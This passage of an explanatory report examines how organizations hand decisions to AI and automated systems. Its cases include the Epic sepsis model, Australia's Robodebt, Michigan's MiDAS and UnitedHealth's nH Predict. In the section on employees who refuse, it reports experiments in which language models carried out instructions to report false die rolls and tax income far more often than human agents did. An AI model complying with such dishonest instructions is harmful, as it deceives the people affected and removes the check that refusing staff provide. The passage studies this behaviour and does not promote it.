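Wiles's explanation is that people who use a tool think of its mistakes as their own, but if they began calling their spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually believe that Steve had made the mistake. That explanation would fit the result, because the name ALEX-3 probably means little to a manager whose company has never treated software as staff. One manager told the researchers that when the company's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

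The increase in escalation is harder to judge. Wiles sees it as managers passing on a job they no longer consider theirs. But a manager who has found few errors may be right to want a second opinion, and the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had missed most of the errors. In the comparison group, 98% asked for another review when it was free, and 45% when it was costly. A company that makes escalation free could end up with a queue of cases that nobody has examined properly.

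Feeling more responsible can also make people want to pass decisions to someone else. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, people judged which display had more dots, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a group. They were just as accurate when deciding for the group but less confident. When a decision affects others, reviewers may therefore escalate cases they could have settled correctly.

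Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who worked on the study with Wiles, report that giving AI an employee's title also did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt the technology, which is the benefit companies hope for. Wiles recommends giving every agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes. By Elish's argument, this would help only if the owner also had the time and authority to check the agent's work.

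### Employees who refuse

Employees can stop harmful decisions by refusing to carry them out, even if checking decisions isn't their job. A manager who wants to deny valid claims needs examiners to write the denials. Some will object or quietly fail to comply, and others may report the manager. An organization that gives their work to AI loses this check unless the AI refuses too.

Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Nature* with 13 experiments and more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, honesty depended on how they gave their instructions:

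| How people delegated the reporting | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

People cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the cheating, as when they could set a dial toward profit and let the machine produce the false reports. Someone who writes a rule to report every roll of one as a six can hardly avoid knowing that it is a lie.

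The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either human agents or language models to carry out. Both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for full cheating in the die task, human agents failed to comply fully in 58% of cases and the models in 7%. In a second task, about reporting income for tax, human agents failed to comply fully in 74% of cases and the models in 39%. The larger danger here was that the models complied more often, since people did not always ask them to cheat more than they asked human agents to.

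The effect could be greater in an organization, where an order often passes through several people. Suppose a dishonest instruction succeeds only if three employees in a row comply, and each does so 42% of the time, as the human agents did in the die task. If they decide independently, it succeeds about 7% of the time. If all three are instead copies of one model that complies 93% of the time, it could succeed close to 93% of the time, because the copies will tend to respond the same way. Real employees would probably refuse less often than this suggests, because they influence one another and, unlike the participants in the experiments, fear a boss who could fire them.

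The 2025 figures come from models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models may well refuse more often, but finding out would require repeating the same tasks with them. In the experiments, adding instructions against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The instructions worked best when they named the specific forbidden act, which requires someone in the organization to have foreseen it and wanted to prevent it.

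A model that refused every openly dishonest request would solve only part of the problem. The people who set a goal of maximum profit never asked for a lie, so the model had no dishonest instruction to refuse. It would have to recognize that pursuing the goal meant cheating, as an examiner might after noticing that a target for denials can't be met by rejecting only invalid claims.

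## Why organizations deploy systems they know to be flawed

An organization can have a good reason to deploy an AI that makes mistakes, because the people who did the work before also made mistakes and often cost more.

### Comparing expected costs

The expected cost of deciding one case is

error rate × cost per error + running cost

Suppose a wrong decision costs a health insurer $200 on average in appeals and corrections, and costs the patient another $400, for example through delayed treatment. The insurer could choose among three arrangements:

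| Arrangement | Error rate | Running cost per claim | Expected cost to the insurer | Expected cost to insurer and patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners alone | 6% | $15 | $27 | $51 |
| AI alone | 8% | $1 | $17 | $49 |
| AI with examiner review | 4% | $10 | $18 | $34 |

Using the AI alone is cheapest for the insurer, even though it makes a third more errors than the examiners. It saves $14 per claim in running costs and loses $4 through extra errors. Replacing the examiners would stop saving money only if each error cost the insurer more than $700. The case for using an AI is stronger when it also makes fewer errors, as the bail algorithm did compared with most judges.

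*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) develops a fuller version of this comparison. It spreads the AI's development cost over every use and adds penalties for unreliability, legal trouble and reputational damage. In its basic model, whichever worker is cheapest after these adjustments gets the whole task. People and AI share a task only if their costs are equal or something else requires it, such as a rule that people must do a minimum share.

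Dropping the reviewers would save the insurer $1 per claim but cost the insurer and patients together $15. An insurer that ignores patients' losses would therefore drop the reviewers, even though they are well worth keeping.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors repeat. Suppose each of 50 examiners has a 1% chance of misreading a new coverage rule, and so does the AI. The expected number of wrong decisions is the same. But if examiners decide the claims, usually no more than one or two will misread the rule, and a colleague may notice. If the AI misreads it, it will misjudge every claim under that rule until somebody finds out. The same error repeated across many people can do far more damage than an equal number of scattered errors, as it did in Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme.

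The calculation also assumes that the decision is reversible, but an insurer that dismisses its examiners can't easily get them back. With 500,000 claims a year, dropping review saves $500,000 a year. If the insurer has a 10% chance each year of having to rebuild the team for $6 million, the expected loss is $600,000 a year, more than the saving. Ford spent three years hiring veteran engineers, which suggests that companies can face this cost in practice.

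### Managers who learn that an algorithm is biased

A manager can't compare an AI with the people it would replace without knowing how well those people perform. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz tested how much this information matters in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020). They ran two online studies, each with about 500 US adults who had management experience. Participants read one case about hiring at a technology company and one about lending at a bank, and said how strongly they would recommend using an algorithm.

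Both cases described the algorithm as accurate but ended with evidence of bias. In the hiring case, 71% of the people it recommended were men. In the lending case, it charged Black and Latino borrowers higher interest rates. The existing process was more biased in both cases. The researchers showed the existing process's figures to a random third of participants, let another third click to see them, and told the rest nothing about them. In the first study, some participants also read an op-ed before deciding on their second case.

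| What managers learned or read | Change in how strongly they recommended the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Bias figures for the existing process | +0.65 standard deviations |
| Engineers would spend six months on the fairness problem | +0.45 |
| Op-ed arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people | +0.19 (borderline significance) |
| Op-ed arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable | −0.28 |

The second row applies to managers who had heard nothing about the existing process. Participants in the second study read an expert's report on the algorithm, and those who read a favorable report recommended the algorithm 1.1 standard deviations more strongly than those who read a critical one. Neither restating the argument in mathematical notation nor giving the expert a doctorate in physics instead of sociology had a consistent effect.

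Managers also seemed to consider their company's legal risk. Those who saw the figures for the existing process rated lawsuits and bad publicity 0.43 standard deviations less likely. The op-ed about unavoidable bias somewhat increased these fears and made managers less inclined to compare the algorithm with the existing process. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit, so a company that returns to human review may lower its risk of a lawsuit without becoming fairer.

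The managers' choices were hypothetical, and managers making real decisions also have to consider budgets and bosses. The algorithm was also less biased than people in the cases the researchers picked. Where people do better than the algorithm, comparing the two ought to discourage adoption.

### Costs, competitors and investors

Organizations may also adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with how well a particular system works. One reason, which came up in the experiments on delegation, is to avoid blame for unpopular decisions. Others come from budgets, competitors and shareholders.

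The most obvious reason is the hope of cutting labor costs. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a Chinese press account of companies that make staff use AI, reports that some employers use it to reduce headcount, and that some employees lost their jobs after helping to train the AI tools. But AI can be expensive too. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies that use AI most heavily spend $7,500 per employee per month on it. Providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, and corporate bills tripled even as the price per token fell sharply, because AI agents call a model repeatedly. An insurer that budgeted $1 per claim might pay much more.

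Many companies can't yet show a return on their AI investments. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) cites 2025 figures from the consulting firm McKinsey. In McKinsey's survey, 88% of organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. About 90% of companies had invested in AI, but fewer than 40% reported measurable gains.

Yalcinkaya and Bidwell take this gap as a sign that companies need to redesign their work around AI. They may be right, but the figures don't show it, since companies that redesign their work may also be better managed. The figures also don't show that AI failed at the other companies. Some may have started using it too recently to see a gain, and others may not have measured one.

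Companies may also adopt AI because their competitors have. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations that are unsure what to do tend to copy others they regard as successful. According to Huxiu, managers' fear of being left behind is a more common motive for AI mandates than efficiency.

AI adoption can spread quickly, as it has in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 32% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 25% planned to within a year. In the 2025 survey, 77% were using it, well above the 57% that would have been if only the hospitals with plans had joined the existing users.

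Imitation could explain this, but so could the software's usefulness. The most common application drafted clinical notes from recordings of visits, which saves doctors time. A survey can't distinguish hospitals that copied their neighbors from hospitals that reached the same conclusion independently.

Pressure from investors is a plausible motive but harder to document, because executives seldom say they bought a system to please shareholders. The nearest evidence concerns technology companies that have spent heavily on their own AI tools. According to Huxiu, these companies need to use the tools widely in-house before they can sell them, which gives them a reason to deploy a tool before it works well. This is a journalist's interpretation of their motives, and it is weak evidence about insurers or hospitals.

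### Targets for using AI

Some employers now measure how much their staff use AI. Huxiu reports that an internet company in Shenzhen wanted AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code, and that programmers who missed the target saw it affect their quarterly reviews. Another company required designers to make more than 40% of their images with AI. The designers had to deliver twice as much work as before and often generated dozens of versions to get one they could use.

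Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied what employees do when they have to meet a target for AI use. A large Chinese medical-device company gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025, but fewer than 15% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they kept missing it.

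The order got people to try the assistant. About 31% of employees used it for the first time in April and another 9% in May. But 95% of users submitted no more than 220 queries a month, and activity jumped as the monthly deadline approached. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

In July, after complaints that meeting the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100. Some branches told their staff immediately, some told them later, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. By comparing branches, Gong and colleagues estimate that the lower target cut usage by 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. About 90% of the drop came from repeated or irrelevant queries, and the number of useful ones hardly changed.

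Sales staff also sold 7% more under the lower target. This gain is surprisingly large for sending a few dozen fewer queries, so it deserves some caution. Sales had followed similar trends in both groups of branches before the change, which makes a coincidence less likely. But nobody assigned the lower target at random, and branches that passed on the news quickly may have differed in other ways.

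A target can therefore mislead the managers who set it. Someone at headquarters who saw only the query counts would have thought the assistant was a great success. Huxiu cites a 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees around the world in which 75% of company leaders considered the past year's AI adoption successful, compared with 45% of employees.

Targets may also weaken review. A programmer whose target is 80% AI-generated code loses credit by rewriting bad code by hand, so leaving it alone may be safer. Fear of replacement can have the same effect. One employee quoted by Huxiu deliberately left the AI's mistakes uncorrected, worried about losing the job once the AI had learned to do it.

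Some large companies have since changed course, mainly because of the expense. Constantin reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart now limit employees' AI use, and that Amazon scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by how much they used AI. Amazon now tells engineers in new guidelines that usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

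### Review for the sake of appearances

An organization can also keep human review in its procedures after it has stopped having any effect. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. These procedures make an organization look legitimate, which helps it keep its funding and customers. When a procedure interferes with the work, the organization may keep it on paper while employees work differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They added that such organizations avoid inspecting their own work too closely and rely on everyone's good faith.

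Suppose an insurer promises regulators that an examiner reviews every denial, then gives each examiner 300 denials a day, or about a minute and a half for each. The examiner's signature satisfies the regulator, but in practice the AI decides. This can happen without anyone planning it, just because the workload grows.

Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests a way to tell whether a review is ceremonial. An insurer that relies on its examiners to catch errors has good reason to learn their catch rate, for example by planting known mistakes ("seeded errors") among the real cases, whereas one that only needs their signatures has a reason not to find out. Plenty of organizations neglect to measure things they care about, so failing to measure doesn't prove that a review is ceremonial, but it leaves the insurer unable to show that the review works.

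AI use can be ceremonial too. Huxiu reports that some employees wrote plans by hand and passed them off as AI output because their managers wouldn't otherwise approve the plans. In that case, decoupling probably protected the work from a bad rule.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often get AI from their electronic health record vendor. Richwine and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk, used models from that vendor. Hospitals that used Epic, the market leader, were 21 percentage points more likely to have predictive AI than hospitals with other vendors, after adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics. This doesn't show that Epic caused the difference, because hospitals that choose Epic may be keener on technology.

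According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, only about 63% of hospitals with machine learning in 2023 evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models. The share rose to about 71% in 2024.

Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a well-known example of a tool that spread before outsiders had tested it properly. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The software alerts staff when a patient's risk score passes a threshold that each hospital sets.

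Epic also rewarded adoption. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a 2021 investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that the program was voluntary, that the sepsis model was free and that hospitals could qualify with another vendor's model. Even so, a hospital that could get Epic's model free had little reason to look for another.

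In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospitalizations at their hospital. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic, the model's developer, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

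Per 1,000 hospitalizations, about 70 patients had sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for about 180 patients. Roughly 22 of them had sepsis, and the model missed the other 48 or so sepsis cases.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers disagreed mostly over what counted as a successful prediction. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore built the model to predict the cases that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition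 was not the useful one for patients.

Epic disputed the findings, arguing that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more patients. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which reflects performance across all thresholds.

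Epic also said that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. They make up about 7% of the sepsis cases in the study, and identifying them would have required alerts on about 6,900 hospitalizations, or 38 for each of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs in the expected-cost formula. Checking 38 patients to save one life would be well worth it, unless the false alarms led nurses to ignore the true ones.

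Other evidence was mixed. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic cited a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system in which Epic's model beat the warning score already in use there. Epic also told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health after Prisma began using the model. Hospitals that install a sepsis alert usually pay more attention to sepsis in other ways too, so the model may not account for the whole drop. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not know which result to expect without testing the model on its own patients.

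Epic released a second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis and trains on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems:

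| Measure | Original model | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site, though most of its alerts were still false alarms. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so hospitals that skip this step may not get the same results. The study didn't examine whether fewer patients died.

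The new version also spread before anyone had published a large outside test of it. Wong and colleagues published one more than three years after the version's release, when 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were already using it. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organizations still using the original version.

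## Government and insurance systems that kept running after warnings

In the 2010s, the governments of Australia and Michigan each kept using an automated system after people repeatedly told them that its results were wrong. They had less excuse than the hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model, because those hospitals could say that no outsider had tested it yet. The insurer UnitedHealth has also faced years of complaints about a tool called nH Predict. It denies that the tool does what critics allege, and a court has yet to decide who is right.

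Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS were rule-based automation, not modern AI. Programmers wrote the rules, and neither system learned from data. They matter here because both governments took people out of a decision and then failed to act on complaints, which can happen with any software. If anything, their errors were easier to prove than those of modern AI, because anyone with a few payslips and a calculator could show that Robodebt's arithmetic was wrong, while a patient can't recompute a prediction drawn from other patients' records.

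### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments, some dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services compared the income people reported while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. Where the two differed, it relied heavily on income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator. Averaging spreads the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights, but a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight.

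Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses the job, claims the benefit and correctly reports no income for the other half.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
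|---|---|---|
| True income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The worker received $6,500 and was entitled to all of it, but now appears to owe 13 × $450, or $5,850.

Such mistakes don't cancel out across many people, because most people claim benefits when they are earning less than usual. Their average income therefore tends to overstate what they earned in those fortnights. The method is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes, who are not typical welfare recipients.

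Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would usually look into a mismatch, for example by getting payslips from the employer. Staff had handled about 20,000 mismatches a year this way. By late 2016 the department was sending about that many letters a week, and recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the department used the averaged figure, and no officer was involved who might have noticed that a recipient had been unemployed for half the year.

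The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, knew of the legal problem before the Robodebt scheme began. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the lawyers' journal LSJ, reports that Human Services set out the idea in June 2014. In November, Social Services got legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found no evidence that anyone had passed this advice on. The government adopted the scheme as a budget measure in 2015 and started it as a pilot that year.

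By the end of 2016, public criticism was heavy. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained to the head of her department in early 2017. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer there, told the commission he had also raised concerns that year, but nothing came of them. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that in September 2017 the legal team at Social Services asked for advice that would justify averaging. By then the lawyers were trying to defend something the department was already doing, rather than find out whether it was legal. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, described the departments' legal advice on averaging as "about as lame as you can get".

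People who appealed often won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt, and other decisions went the same way. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at this first level, and they weren't binding in later cases. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where the decision would have been public, but it never did. It canceled the debts of people who won and kept averaging everyone else's income.

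The Robodebt scheme survived both tribunal decisions and inquiries by several official watchdogs (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The royal commission's report criticized the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as well as the departments (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*).

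Litigation eventually forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. The first test case stalled in 2019 after the department recalculated the claimant's debt as zero, which left the court little to rule on. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and about a week later it conceded Amato's case in the Federal Court. This was five years after the legal advice and nearly three years after the public outcry.

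In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from roughly 381,000 of them. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Some of this was deliberate. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes describes public servants going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings. She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. A better reviewer would not have helped much, because the people in charge did not want to hear what was wrong.

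### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which determined whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' and spread each employer's quarterly earnings figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, which was Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned about $460 in every week of the claim.

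Michigan's MiDAS system could record fraud, not just a debt. Fraud requires intent, which an investigator would normally have to establish. MiDAS instead sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked, and recorded fraud if no satisfactory answer arrived within about ten days. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people who faced bills of tens of thousands of dollars.

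Claimants and a labor union sued in federal court in April 2015, and FOX 17, a local television station, ran a series of reports on the system over the following year. Automatic fraud findings ended in August 2015, after 22 months. That fall the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. The state auditor's reports came in 2016, too late to stop the practice, but they documented how badly it had worked. One found that the agency had not properly told people why it was accusing them.

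The agency then had to review its old decisions. By early 2017 it had examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without any employee involvement and had reversed 20,965 (93%). It still had about 28,000 other findings from 2013 to 2015 to review. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed so far that year.

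Employees were reportedly involved in some way in the findings in this second group. If so, the comparison suggests that human involvement helped, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. And if almost half of the fraud findings that employees were involved in were still wrong, they can't have checked them very thoroughly.

The state kept using MiDAS, and during the pandemic the software's limits helped dishonest claimants instead. In a reply to auditors, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) says that nobody had programmed MiDAS to let the agency rule on some kinds of fraud in the emergency benefit programs, so the agency could not impose the related penalties. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled only in 2022 that people harmed by the software could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

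### nH Predict

nH Predict is a statistical prediction tool, so it is closer to modern AI than Robodebt or MiDAS. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020. It compares a patient leaving the hospital with similar past patients and estimates how much the patient will recover, how long they will stay in a skilled nursing facility and what help they will need afterward.

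The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. An insurer can deny nursing care by refusing to approve the admission in advance, which is called prior authorization, or by stopping payment during the stay. The lawsuit over nH Predict is mainly about payments stopped mid-stay.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter (2026), a prominent critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to cut off care, although it had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and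 physicians would decide.

UnitedHealth Group rejects this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which describes the tool as an aid to planning a patient's discharge. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company adds that coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization since May 2023. They still use it to help schedule reviews of a patient's stay.

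Those dates could matter a great deal. Even if a physician signs every denial, as the company says, a prediction could influence when anyone asks whether to stop paying. A Senate investigation found a patient for whom the tool had projected a stay of 16.6 days. The denial came on day 17, according to the patient's lawyer. One case can't show a pattern, and the prediction may simply have been accurate.

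Potter cites internal documents, first reported by STAT, in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length its tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, though the company may have applied the target to an average over many patients. Staff under that pressure would have little room to act on information the tool didn't use.

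*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found using company data that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The staff found no sign that patients' needs had fallen. They did not establish that nH Predict caused the rise, but called the figures troubling whether technology or human discretion was responsible. UnitedHealthcare told them that the tool never made admission decisions.

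The same report describes tests of other software at UnitedHealthcare. One tool, which pointed clinicians to evidence in a patient's file, saved six to ten minutes per review. In tests, another tool, which sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for manual review, sped up handling and increased denials. In its minutes, the company attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That is possible, but without an independent check of those cases, no one can tell whether the extra denials were correct.

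No court has ruled on the central allegation. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs pursue the claim that the company broke its own contract. The company sought to limit the evidence it had to hand over. In March, a magistrate judge's *Order* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required it to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how its internal AI review board oversaw it. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations, but not the source code or underlying data. The judge did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

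In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied nearly all the allegations. The court had not yet certified a class, so the named plaintiffs could not yet represent other patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) called for the case to be ready for trial around December 2027, but the court has since extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose further changes.

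Nobody can therefore say how many patients the tool affected, or whether it wrongly affected any. UnitedHealthcare's plans began using it in July 2019. STAT reported on it in March 2023. According to the company, coordinators stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023, the same month as a Senate hearing on the subject. The timing suggests that publicity had some effect, but the company gave no reason for the change in its filing.

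### What a reversal rate shows

The most quoted number in the nH Predict case is a 90% error rate. Potter explains that it comes from the complaint and means that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they are not a random sample. They are more likely to have a strong case, a persistent family or a doctor willing to do the paperwork. The error rate among the other denials could therefore be very low or very high.

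If a share *a* of denials goes to appeal and a share *r* of those appeals succeeds, and every successful appeal corrects a real error, then the error rate for all denials lies between

*ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*)

The complaint's figures, including the 90%, are compatible with any error rate from 0.18% to 99.98%. The lower limit assumes that every denial without an appeal was right, and the upper limit assumes that they were all wrong.

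Medicare Advantage offers a rare chance to compare appeals with a random sample. In HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's inspector general drew 250 prior authorization denials at random from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. The inspector general estimated that 13% of denials were for care that met Medicare's rules. In the same year patients appealed 7.5% of denials, and about 83% of appeals succeeded, according to the health research group KFF. If every successful appeal corrected an error and every failed one did not, these figures would fit together as follows:

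| Per 1,000 denials in 2019 | Appealed | Not appealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62 | 68 | 130 |
| Right | 13 | 857 | 870 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Treating the reversal rate as the error rate would overstate errors more than sixfold. Still, the appeals process left more than half of the wrong denials in place. The table is only an illustration, because KFF covered more insurers than the inspector general did. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends in a missing record, so the original denial may have been reasonable given the file.

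A very high reversal rate is still a bad sign, because an insurer that overturns almost every denial that is appealed can't have much confidence in its first decisions. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of these denials and won 95% of the time, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). For UnitedHealthcare the share was 99.7%, according to a letter two senators sent the company from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

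The formula implies that at least 17% of the denials in June 2024 were wrong, if the reversals were justified. That minimum is higher than the 13% estimated for all kinds of care in 2019. It is not evidence about nH Predict, though, because these were decisions about admission, and the company says its staff had stopped using the tool for those a year earlier.

Changes in the reversal rate are just as hard to interpret. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports a rate of 80.7%, while KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports 67% for 2025. Insurers may have made fewer mistakes, or more patients with weak cases may have appealed. The two figures also come from different datasets.

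The same confusion arose in Michigan. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) says that MiDAS had a 92% error rate, because only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. When the agency reviewed its old cases, that figure proved about right for the findings MiDAS had made alone but nearly double the error rate for the others. Only a review that included people who hadn't appealed could show this difference.

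The Senate report describes a UnitedHealthcare group that met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to correct doubtful denials before sending them out, or to deny care mainly to people who were unlikely to appeal. The second use would lower the insurer's reversal rate while more patients went without care. The meeting is not evidence that UnitedHealthcare used a model in either way.

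### Which checks acted

| Check | Robodebt | MiDAS | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal legal advice | Warned in 2014; officials did not act on it | None made public | None made public |
| Front-line staff | Some objected; managers carried on | Absent from many fraud findings until 2015 | Physicians sign denials; their independence is in dispute |
| Appeals | Canceled single debts; the scheme continued | Overturned most findings that reached them; poor notices kept people from appealing in time | Overturn most denials that reach them; few patients appeal |
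| Auditors and watchdogs | Inquired but did not stop it | Reported after automatic findings had ended | Criticized insurers' denials generally, not the tool |
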